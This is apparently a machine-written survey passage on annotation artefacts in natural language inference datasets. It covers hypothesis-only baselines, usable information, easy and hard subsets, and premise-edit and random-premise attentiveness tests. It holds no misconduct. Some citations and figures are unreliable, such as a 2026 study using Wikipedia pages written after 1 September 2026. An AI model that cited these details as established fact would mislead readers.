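$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

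Here V is the family of models, H_V(Y) is the average penalty for the copy with empty input, and H_V(Y | X) is the average penalty for the copy that receives the hypotheses. In the balanced example with 300 items, knowing whether a hypothesis contains a negation provides 0.17 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1.58. In the skewed version, it still provides 0.04 bits, even though accuracy stays at 60%. The measure can therefore detect cues that shift the label probabilities without changing the most likely label. It also allows a fairer comparison between balanced and skewed datasets, because the copy with empty input accounts for the label frequencies.

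*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced the idea of usable information, motivating it with encrypted messages. In classical information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the original, even if nobody can decode it. Usable information counts only what a particular family of models can extract, so it depends on the learner, as hypothesis-only accuracy does.

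Ethayarajh and colleagues measured several parts of the SNLI input with BERT. The table gives the average number of bits for each label.

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| The same words in random order | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Words that occur in both sentences | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 |
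| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

The hypothesis alone provides about 0.57 bits of information about the label, nearly half of what BERT extracts from the full input. The premise alone provides almost none, as expected, because the workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise. The premise is therefore a useful control, since the method gives a value close to zero for an input that should not reveal the label.

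The measure also works for single items. Suppose the copy with empty input gives each label a probability of one third, and the hypothesis-only copy gives "contradiction" a probability of 99% because the hypothesis contains "nobody". If the item is a contradiction, the value is 1.57 bits. If the item is an entailment, and the hypothesis-only copy gave that label 0.5%, the value is about −6 bits, because the cue made the prediction much worse.

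These heavy penalties make the average sensitive to overconfidence. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on the full SNLI input for ten epochs, usable information ended at its lowest value, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak. A low number of bits can therefore come from training for too long, so it makes sense to report accuracy too.

### Results on ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues trained their recurrent network on the hypotheses of ten datasets and compared it with the majority-label baseline. In JOCI, the only one not yet described, automatic systems generated most of the hypotheses, and workers rated how likely each one was, given the premise, from impossible to very likely. The table orders the datasets by size. Its last column gives the corrected score, the share of the baseline's errors that the network avoids.

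| Dataset | Total items | Constant answer (%) | Hypothesis only (%) | Gain (points) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 3,400 | 49.95 | 49.95 | 0 | 0 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.27 | 85.27 | 0 | 0 |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.87 | 56.87 | 0 | 0 |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.40 | 42.40 | 0 | 0 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 60.04 | 66.56 | 6.52 | 0.16 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 57.26 | 62.61 | 5.35 | 0.13 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 57.48 | 61.11 | 3.63 | 0.09 |
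| SPR | 150,000 | 65.44 | 86.57 | 21.13 | 0.61 |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | 35.45 | 55.52 | 20.07 | 0.31 |
| SNLI | 550,000 | 34.28 | 69.00 | 34.72 | 0.53 |

The sizes are approximate. The MultiNLI figures are for development items from the training genres, and the others are for test items.

The classifier beat the majority-label baseline on six datasets. On SNLI it doubled the baseline's accuracy, and on MultiNLI its gain was a little over half as large. Poliak and colleagues think the wider range of genres may have reduced the artefacts in MultiNLI. On the other four datasets, the classifier gave every item the majority label.

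Poliak and colleagues found no general trend linking these results to how people built the datasets. However, the four datasets without a gain are the four smallest, with at most 10,000 items each. Their hypotheses may contain few cues, or the network may have had too few examples to learn them.

In two of the four datasets, MPE and DPR, the lack of a gain probably reflects a real scarcity of simple cues. In MPE, even the words most strongly associated with a label are weak cues. For example, 51% of hypotheses containing "sitting" are contradictions, compared with 42% of all test items. In DPR, few words occur mostly with one label.

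On ADD-1, however, looking up the inserted adjective beats always predicting the majority label by seven points. The lookup has an advantage because it uses only the inserted word, whereas a hypothesis-only classifier has to learn which word matters. Even so, the network's failure to improve on 85.27% shows that a small, very skewed dataset can hide a strong cue.

### Where the gains on SPR and FN+ come from

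SPR has the highest corrected score of all ten datasets, including SNLI. The network even beat 80.6%, the best published result for models that received the premises. Each SPR hypothesis states that a participant in an event had one of 16 properties, such as being sentient or having moved. Poliak and colleagues list the accuracy for each property, so the gain can be divided into two parts.

On the development items, always giving the same label scores 65.3%. Giving each property its own most common label raises this to 74.9%, because some properties rarely vary (almost no participants changed possession, for example). The network scores 86.2%, so nearly half of its gain over the single label is available from the name of the property, and the rest must come from the remaining words. Those words help a lot for "sentient", where the network scores 94.4% and the property's most common label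 scores 76.3%, but barely help for "moved", where the scores are 93.5% and 93.2%.

The gain on FN+ is much smaller. Always answering "not entailed" gets every non-entailed item right and every entailed item wrong. On the development data, the network identified 44% of the entailed items but mislabelled 24% of the others. Because non-entailed items are more numerous, these errors cancelled most of the benefit, leaving a net gain of 5.6 points. Bad grammar, the cue that Poliak and colleagues found in this dataset, helps with some items but is far from reliable.

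### Hypotheses written by language models

When language models write the hypotheses, the artefacts can be stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, trained classifiers on hypotheses written by SNLI's workers and by three language models from 2023, then tested every classifier on every source. Each training set had 133,629 items and each test set 6,525. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of Naive Bayes, then that of BERT.

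| Source of the training hypotheses | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral 7B | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.96 |

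Without any premises, BERT labelled 96% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly. Most surprisingly, classifiers trained only on people's hypotheses (first row) did much better on GPT-4's hypotheses (0.82 and 0.88) than on new ones from people (0.64 and 0.72). GPT-4 seems to have used many of the same patterns as the workers, but more consistently. In the other direction, BERT trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored only 0.65 on SNLI, perhaps because the workers also used patterns that GPT-4 didn't.

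SNLI may have been in GPT-4's training data, so Proebsting and Poliak checked whether GPT-4 had copied it. They compared the words in each GPT-4 hypothesis with those in the SNLI hypothesis for the same premise and label. On average, the two shared only 20% of their combined vocabulary. This rules out wholesale copying, though GPT-4 could still have picked up the workers' style from SNLI or from the examples in the instructions.

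Wrong labels do not explain the high scores either. The researchers read 300 items from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. GPT-4's individual items were about as valid as the workers', but the problem was that items with the same label were too similar to each other.

The cues were also more concentrated in the models' hypotheses than in SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak repeated the Naive Bayes test with only the ten most informative words. The classifier still scored over 60% on each model's hypotheses, but barely beat the majority-label baseline on SNLI. SNLI's crowd workers seem to have had many habits that each affected a small part of the data, while each language model relied heavily on a few.

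These hypotheses came straight from the models, without any filtering or special effort to avoid artefacts. Havaldar and colleagues made such an effort when they used Gemini-Pro to write INLI, a dataset of 40,000 hypotheses. INLI divides entailments into explicit ones, which follow from the wording, and implied ones, which need a further step of reasoning. In an early version, neutral hypotheses were much shorter than the others, and nearly all contradictions contained a negation. They then had Gemini-Pro turn each implied entailment into an explicit entailment, a neutral hypothesis and a contradiction by changing only the necessary words. It also paraphrased most of the results.

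Even without the premises, T5-XXL labelled 59.5% of INLI's hypotheses correctly. INLI has four balanced labels, so a constant answer would score 25%. Corrected for that baseline, T5-XXL's score is 0.46, close to its 0.45 on MultiNLI, a dataset with well-known artefacts. Havaldar and colleagues nevertheless consider the 59.5% to be in line with other benchmarks and a sign that INLI does not have many artefacts.

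Accuracy was highest for explicit entailments, at 72.7%. Havaldar and colleagues explain that in the part of INLI about social situations, the other three kinds of hypothesis deal with social norms, while explicit entailments do not. The topic of a hypothesis can thus reveal its label even when its length and grammar do not.

### The baseline in recent corpora

The hypothesis-only baseline is now a common check on new NLI data, but its results are easy to misread. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) compares classifiers that received only hypotheses with classifiers that received both sentences. It concludes that its dataset has no hypothesis-only artefacts because the hypothesis-only scores were much lower. *SEA-NLI* also points to a large drop in scores when the premise is removed.

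Such a drop shows that the premises are useful, but not that the hypotheses are free of cues. On SNLI, ELECTRA-small falls from 89.4% to 61.6% without the premises, yet SNLI has many artefacts. Detecting them requires comparing the hypothesis-only score with the score from always giving the same label. The classifiers in the scientific study were also trained on a different dataset, MSciNLI+, so they could find only cues that the two datasets share.

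Some researchers use the baseline while they are still building a dataset. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) did this in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* with HEntailment, a collection of 173,460 Hebrew items from existing question-answering, summarisation and paraphrase data. The entailed hypotheses come from the original annotations. Fixed rules turn some of them into contradictions, for example by changing the year in "The inflation rate in Israel in 1952 was 66%" to 1949.

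For each rule, Keinan and Tsarfaty trained a hypothesis-only classifier to tell the new contradictions from the entailments, a task on which guessing scores 50%. Negating the verb was so easy to detect that the classifier reached 98% accuracy on one of the sources. Keinan and Tsarfaty dropped this rule and five others. For the remaining rules, accuracy ranged from 52% for swapping one person's name for another to 71% for replacing an adjective with its opposite. Testing the rules separately shows which step of the construction creates a cue, which can't be determined from a single score for the finished dataset.

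They then compared HEntailment with HebNLI, a Hebrew translation of MultiNLI, and LCHAIM, a translation of another English dataset. To keep the comparison fair, they trained every classifier on 5,700 hypotheses and tested it on 708, with balanced labels in both sets. One classifier used weighted counts of single words, and the other was a pretrained multilingual encoder.

| Dataset | Single words | Pretrained encoder |
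|---|---|---|
| HEntailment | 0.407 | 0.424 |
| LCHAIM | 0.435 | 0.466 |
| HebNLI | 0.470 | 0.578 |

The margin of error is about 0.036. The classifier using single words scores six points higher on HebNLI than on HEntailment, but the pretrained encoder scores 15 points higher. The weaker learner would therefore have greatly understated how much more the hypotheses in HebNLI reveal. The encoder's score of 0.578 shows that a pretrained model can learn artefacts from only a few thousand hypotheses. This makes the zero gains on SICK and the other small datasets in the 2018 study less convincing, because the network in that study had no pretraining beyond its word vectors.

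HEntailment's scores are low but clearly above one third, so some cues remain. Keinan and Tsarfaty point out that neither HEntailment nor HebNLI reaches the 0.72 that BERT achieved on SNLI. That comparison is less informative, because BERT had more than 20 times as many training hypotheses.

On the full HEntailment corpus, where only 17.6% of the items are contradictions, a hypothesis-only classifier did worse than the majority-label baseline on four of the five sources. Weak cues can let a classifier beat 33.3% on balanced data but still not help it do better than always predicting a common label.

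## Testing whether a trained model relies on the artefacts

A hypothesis-only baseline can show that a dataset contains cues, but a full-input model trained on the same data may not use them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the situation to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if the examples lack the context, but may learn to do the task properly if the context is available.

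A case from outside NLI shows that models can differ in how much they rely on the same cue. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied language models that read the log of an AI agent's run and name the step where the agent went wrong. In 310 of the 311 logs in one set, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the faulty step, an unintended result of how the dataset's makers inserted the errors. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue but not the error. GPT-4.1, which they had not trained on these logs, fell about 4 points from 58.8%. Two smaller models that they had trained on the labels fell between 31 and 99 points from almost 100%.

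### Easy and hard subsets

The simplest test for NLI needs no new data. A researcher splits the test set into an easy subset, which a hypothesis-only baseline gets right, and a hard subset, which it gets wrong, then scores full-input models on each. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText as the baseline and scored three of the best NLI models of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the MultiNLI items come from the training genres.

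| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN) | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artefacts and that researchers had overestimated the models. Tsuchiya, who used Naive Bayes to divide SNLI into easy and hard subsets, found even larger gaps for two recurrent networks. One scored 87.8% on the easy subset and 57.8% on the hard one, and the other scored 90.1% and 65.6%.

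The two subsets also show where a model's advantage over the baseline comes from. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference between their scores, so

$$\text{model accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy} = \text{gains} - \text{losses}$$

Gains are the share of all items that only the model gets right, and losses are the share that only the baseline gets right. The easy subset is the 67% of SNLI that fastText gets right, and the hard subset is the other 33%. DIIN gets 72.7% of the hard subset right, for a gain of 0.33 × 72.7 = 24.0 points. It gets 6.6% of the easy subset wrong, for a loss of 0.67 × 6.6 = 4.4 points. The net gain of 19.6 points matches the difference between DIIN's 86.5% and fastText's 67.0%, apart from rounding.

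A model that copied fastText's answers would have no gains and score zero on the hard subset. DIIN corrects almost three quarters of fastText's errors, so it must be using something that fastText does not, most likely the premise. Xu and Gao recommend reporting gains and losses separately because they can cancel out. In one of their datasets, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier each found 82 of 163 faulty steps, but each found 46 that the other missed.

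The gap between the subsets is harder to interpret, because the baseline's errors define the hard subset. In the earlier example of 300 items, the baseline answers "contradiction" for all 60 hypotheses with a negation. The 48 that are contradictions go into the easy subset and the other 12 go into the hard one, so no hypothesis with a negation in the hard subset is a contradiction. Any model that treats negation as evidence of contradiction will do worse there, even if it also uses the premise. Gururangan and colleagues point out that hard items may still contain artefacts, since removing every contradiction with "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

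Hard items may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues, such as wrong labels. Suppose 5% of SNLI's labels are wrong, which is plausible because Proebsting and Poliak disagreed with 7.3% of those they checked. A baseline that follows typical wording would match only about 15% of the wrong labels, so most of these items would be in the hard subset. About 1% of easy items and 13% of hard items would then have wrong labels. A model that always found the true label would score 99% on the easy subset and 87% on the hard one. That 12-point gap is more than half of DIIN's, yet it would involve no reliance on artefacts.

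Results from a model without special training on SNLI also suggest that the gap has several causes. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 96.3% on 276 easy items and 85.6% on 285 hard ones. An NLI-trained RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder similar to BERT, fell further, from 98.9% to 83.1%. GPT-4o's gap of about 11 points could mean that the hard items are harder for any model, or that GPT-4o had picked up the workers' habits, since its pretraining data may have included SNLI.

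Dividing the test set this way controls only for cues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model can use this overlap without understanding either sentence, but a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect it. Ignatev and colleagues suspected that the overlap cue is stronger in the hard subset, because a rule that ranks hypotheses by shared wording scored 44.6% there and 39.1% on the easy items. Chance could explain this difference, because the samples are small and its standard error is about 4 points.

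### Removing the premise from a trained model

A more direct approach is to test a model trained on full inputs after removing the information in the premise. Tsuchiya replaced every word of the premises with the unknown-word symbol and retested the two recurrent networks.

| Input | First network, all | First network, easy | First network, hard | Second network, all | Second network, easy | Second network, hard |
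|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full premise | 76.8 | 87.8 | 57.8 | 81.4 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Blanked premise | 54.1 | 66.0 | 33.7 | 48.6 | 56.7 | 34.7 |

Giving every item the same label scores 34.3%, so the networks kept 47% and 30% of their advantage over that baseline. The better network lost more, which suggests that it had depended more on the premise. Tsuchiya concluded that on easy items the networks were predicting labels from the hypotheses rather than doing inference.

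That conclusion is too strong, because the networks had never seen a premise made only of unknown words. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) object in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that this test cannot separate a model's use of the premise from its reaction to unfamiliar input. A model that normally relies on cues could drop to chance because the strange input disrupts it. A high score could come from a model that falls back on the hypothesis only when it has nothing else to use.

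Ignatev and colleagues made the input less strange by replacing each premise with the ordinary sentence "Something is happening." RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy items, but for only 28.1% of the hard ones. They used this 23-point gap to measure reliance on the hypothesis. They also tested two systems that generate a picture from the premise and judge the hypothesis against it, and found gaps of 12 and 8.5 points.

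However, even a system without such reliance would have a gap. Almost nothing follows from "Something is happening", so the right answer is now nearly always neutral. The accuracies that Ignatev and colleagues report for each label imply that 88 of the 276 easy items and 70 of the 285 hard ones were originally neutral. Always answering "neutral" would therefore score 31.9% on the easy items and 24.6% on the hard ones, a gap of 7 points. RoBERTa's gap is three times as large, so it seems to be choosing labels from the hypotheses. But the smallest gap of the three, 8.5 points, is weak evidence of any reliance.

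### Editing the premise so that the label changes

Label-changing edits avoid the problem of empty premises. If someone rewrites the premise so that a different label becomes correct, a model that relies only on the hypothesis will keep its old answer and be wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger tested RoBERTa this way after training it on SNLI. It scored 91% on the ordinary test set, and a version trained without the premises scored 70%.

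The two researchers chose items likely to contain cues, because either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple classifier using short word sequences from both sentences had labelled them correctly. One researcher then rewrote each premise by hand and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a lush green field. In the new premise, the girl sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the new premise entails the hypothesis.

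Srikanth and Rudinger edited 50 items for each of the six possible changes from one of the three labels to another. The table shows how often the full-input RoBERTa predicted the new label.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. A model that ignored the premise would have failed on nearly all these items, so RoBERTa was clearly using the premise. The edits could have introduced new cues, for instance if "Sahara" in the premise made "desert" in the hypothesis easy to match. To check, Srikanth and Rudinger ran the word-sequence classifier on the edited items, and it scored only 16%.

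The 73% is also closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. The second researcher labelled the edited items without knowing the intended labels, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.78. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and with three balanced labels this value means that the two sets matched on about 85% of the items. Some of RoBERTa's errors may therefore be on items whose new label is debatable.

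The exception is the change from neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa succeeded only 42% of the time and often still answered "neutral". With 50 items, the margin of error is about 14 points, which is too small to explain the shortfall. RoBERTa recognised entailment in 90% of the items that had been contradictions, so entailment was not difficult in general. One explanation is that RoBERTa had learned to associate the added details typical of neutral hypotheses with the neutral label. Another is that entailment is harder to recognise when a hypothesis has more details, because the premise has to support all of them, whereas it needs to conflict with only one to contradict the hypothesis.

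Srikanth and Rudinger repeated the experiment on a related task, in which a model predicts whether an update makes a hypothesis more or less likely, given a premise. A version of RoBERTa given only the updates scored 65%. The full-input version scored 82% on the original items, and 75% and 76% after edits in the two directions. They conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a full-input model might be ignoring the context, but cannot prove that it does.

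This experiment covers one model and 300 SNLI items, because writing such edits by hand is slow. RoBERTa did not give the new label on roughly a quarter of the items, and the overall score does not show how many of those failures came from cues.

### Swapping in a random premise

Elazar and colleagues automated the idea with their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on each item and keep those for which it answers "entailment" or "contradiction".
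2. Replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen item.
3. Run the model again on the new pair.
4. Count how often the answer changes, using five random premises per item.

In symbols, for a model f, premise p, hypothesis h and random premise p′,

$$\text{attentiveness} = \Pr\left[f(p', h) \neq f(p, h) \mid f(p, h) \neq \text{neutral}\right]$$

The test assumes that two unrelated sentences are neutral. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 new pairs from each dataset by hand. The original answer was wrong for all 50 new MultiNLI pairs, so exceptions probably make up less than 6% of the whole dataset. Only 70% of the new SNLI pairs were neutral, and they excluded that dataset. SNLI's captions often mention "a man" or "a woman", and its labels assume that both sentences describe the same scene. An unrelated caption about a man at a chalkboard therefore contradicts a hypothesis about a person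 walking over rough ground. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* describes a related convention, in which readers assume that anything important missing from the caption is also missing from the picture.

The table gives results for models trained on each dataset. RTE combines items from early entailment competitions. Workers and a language model created WANLI together. QQP and PAWS are paraphrase datasets, where the expected answer after a swap is "not a paraphrase". The baseline column gives the best score of any model trained on only one sentence from each pair.

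| Dataset | Majority label (%) | Best partial-input baseline (%) | Attentiveness of full-input models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 52.7 | 63.2 | 97.0–100 |
| WANLI | 48.3 | 55.7 | 97.8–99.8 |
| MultiNLI | 35.4 | 61.7 | 46.9–81.8 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 78.8 | 97.1–99.9 |
| PAWS | 55.8 | 58.6 | 78.7–100 |

MultiNLI stands out because its most accurate model, DeBERTa-large, scored 91.3% but kept its answer for 31% of the random premises. Exceptions to the neutrality assumption are far too rare to explain this. In five of the six model families, the larger version was more accurate than the smaller one but less attentive. The exception was T5-1.1, whose smaller version had hardly learned the task. It scored 60.9% with the premises and 56.4% without them, and it was the least attentive of all the models.

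A strong partial-input baseline did not reliably predict low attentiveness. On QQP, the baseline beat the majority label by almost 16 points, but all the full-input models were at least 97% attentive. On PAWS, RoBERTa-large did no better than the majority label when given only one sentence, yet when given both, it labelled 21% of the random pairs as paraphrases. A single-sentence cue detected by the baseline cannot explain those labels.

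The difference between these findings and Srikanth and Rudinger's is smaller than their conclusions suggest. Both teams tested the base version of RoBERTa, which gave the new label for 73% of the edited SNLI items and changed its answer for 73.4% of the MultiNLI items given a random premise. Srikanth and Rudinger emphasise that the model usually responds to the premise, while Elazar and colleagues emphasise that it often does not. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the edited items were chosen for their cues and required a specific new label, whereas any change of answer counted as success in the swap test. An unrelated premise should also be easier to notice than a carefully edited one.

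Elazar and colleagues also tested models that learn from a few examples in the prompt instead of from training on the dataset. GPT-3 became more accurate on MultiNLI as the number of examples grew, but less attentive:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7 | 92.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| 6 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
| 9 | 77.4 | 62.0 |

One suggested explanation is that GPT-3 may have memorised MultiNLI items during pretraining. Memorisation alone does not explain why the results changed with the number of examples in the prompt, since the pretraining was the same in every case. The examples may have shown GPT-3 what hypotheses with each label look like, or made it more or less likely to answer "neutral". However, high accuracy does not require low attentiveness. Flan-T5-XL, a model trained on instructions for more than 1,800 tasks, was over 89% accurate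 on MultiNLI and about 99% attentive, both without examples and with three.

Elazar and colleagues added items with random premises, labelled neutral, to the MultiNLI training data for T5-large. The model's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary items stayed at 89.3%. Ordinary accuracy therefore did not reflect a large difference in how the model treated the premise. Adding such items to GPT-3's prompt worked less well, raising attentiveness from 66.2% to 76.7% but lowering accuracy from 77.4% to 66.4%.

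High attentiveness is still weak evidence of inference. A model could pass by checking only whether the two sentences share any words, because random pairs rarely do. T5-large may have learned to do this from the additional items. The test also leaves out every item the model first labels neutral. Low attentiveness is more informative, because a model that keeps answering "contradiction" whatever the premise must be getting that answer largely from the hypothesis.

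### Answers from a language model's own knowledge

A language model might answer from the hypothesis because of annotation artefacts, or because it already treats the hypothesis as true. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the second possibility with LLaMA-65B, PaLM-540B and GPT-3.5 (which Elazar and colleagues call GPT-3). They gave each model four worked examples but no training on the task.

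McKenna and colleagues changed only the relation in the premise and kept the names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. They also had each model separately label the hypothesis as true, false or unknown. Models were about twice as likely to wrongly predict entailment from the new premise when they labelled the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). A manual check found that 9.6% of the new premises did entail the hypothesis, so some predictions counted as wrong were correct, but too few to explain the doubling.

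They then divided the original items much as Gururangan and colleagues had, but by whether the models judged the hypothesis true instead of by a baseline's answers. Their score is 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect performance. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on items where this judgement matched the label (true with entailment, or not true with non-entailment), but only 10.8 on the others. Replacing the names with placeholders such as "location X" brought the two scores closer, to 67.1 and 18.8. The models seem to use names to recall facts, and then accept the hypothesis because of those facts.

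A hypothesis-only baseline trained on the dataset might detect none of this, because the relevant knowledge comes from pretraining, not from how people wrote the items. It would also miss a second cue that McKenna and colleagues found. Specific verbs are usually rarer than general ones, and specific statements often entail general ones, as sprinting entails running. The models predicted entailment more often when the relation in the premise was rarer than the one in the hypothesis, even when the premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. When placeholders replaced names, this difference in frequency made wrong predictions of entailment 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely.

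*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that training on NLI data makes language models rely more on this frequency cue, and that the trained models do poorly on items where the cue points to the wrong answer. Because the cue comes from comparing the premise with the hypothesis, a model can use the premise and still rely on a shortcut.

### Corrupted inputs and large language models

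Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, compared cues and memorisation as explanations for how large language models behave on corrupted inputs. They tested eight language models and several trained encoders on MultiNLI and other datasets, using 19 kinds of corruption. These included removing all the nouns, keeping only nouns and verbs, shuffling the words and deleting the premise.

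Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{corrupted}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here s is accuracy and c is chance level. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary MultiNLI data, scores 87.8% on complete items and 72.8% when the nouns are removed. Chance level is 33.3%, so it keeps 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, and R is 72%.

Corruption also pushes language models towards a single answer, which can look like a loss of information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI items when the nouns were removed, compared with 52% of complete items. Where Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had access to a model's scores for each possible answer, they corrected for this by subtracting the answer's average score over all items, separately for each kind of corruption, before picking the highest. This removes a constant preference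 without using the correct labels. The correction raised DeepSeek's retention from 22% to 49%, so raw accuracy would have exaggerated its loss.

They compared MultiNLI with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset in which people wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. The table gives retention without nouns, averaged over ANLI's three parts.

| System | MultiNLI (%) | ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained on NLI data) | 72 | 24 |
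| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |

Every system except Grok 4.7 retained far more on MultiNLI. Grok was the only one that reasoned before answering, but its figures come from just 400 items per dataset and lack the correction for answer preferences. Model size made little difference. The two OLMo models had the same training data, and the larger one retained almost the same share as the smaller, despite having more than four times as many parameters.

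One possible explanation is that MultiNLI's cues remain when nouns are removed. Negation words do, for example, and a hypothesis-only classifier scores 54.3% on MultiNLI but only 42% to 43% on ANLI. Memorisation is another possibility, because MultiNLI is old and widely copied. A third is that ANLI items depend more on specific details. Removing numbers reduces the open models' above-chance performance by 2% to 4% on MultiNLI but by about a third on ANLI, so removing nouns may also remove more of the information a reader needs on ANLI.

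The evidence for memorisation is weak. The OLMo models' training data are public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of the data for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found matches for about 72% of the premises in ANLI's first two parts, which come from Wikipedia, but for only 21% of MultiNLI's. If familiar text made models robust, they should have done better on ANLI than on MultiNLI. The researchers also compared items with and without matching premises in 80 combinations of model, dataset and corruption. Only seven differences were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and they went in both directions. However, the search finds only exact copies, so the models may still have seen the items in another form.

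To test for cues, the researchers again divided MultiNLI into easy and hard subsets. This time they compared how much accuracy each subset lost, which is more informative than comparing scores because it allows for differences in difficulty. When they removed the nouns, the drop in accuracy was smaller on easy items than on hard ones, by 7.5 points for the larger OLMo model, 4.0 for the smaller one and 2.0 for Qwen. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes words like "not" and "never", the drop was 2.3 to 4.4 points larger on easy items, as one would expect if small grammatical words carry the cues. But the other five language models did not show the same pattern. With nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones.

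The strongest evidence comes from items that no model could have memorised. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses in two styles, one following MultiNLI's instructions and examples and the other avoiding the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 items in the first style and 148 in the second. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5% on the first set and 41.9% on the second. The table shows how much accuracy the tested language models retained on each set.

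| System | No nouns, MultiNLI style (%) | No nouns, cue-free (%) | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style (%) | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
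| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed from the text, all eight models retained more of their performance on the items in MultiNLI's style. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free items. This reversal rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that items in MultiNLI's style are easier to solve no matter which words are removed. Subject matter is also unlikely to explain the result, because the premises in both sets came from the same sources.

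With about 150 items per style, a difference as small as DeepSeek's (53% against 49%) could be chance. The models all answered the same items, so the eight results in the same direction are not independent. The comparison is also limited because the cue-free hypotheses were longer and most items had only one person's label.

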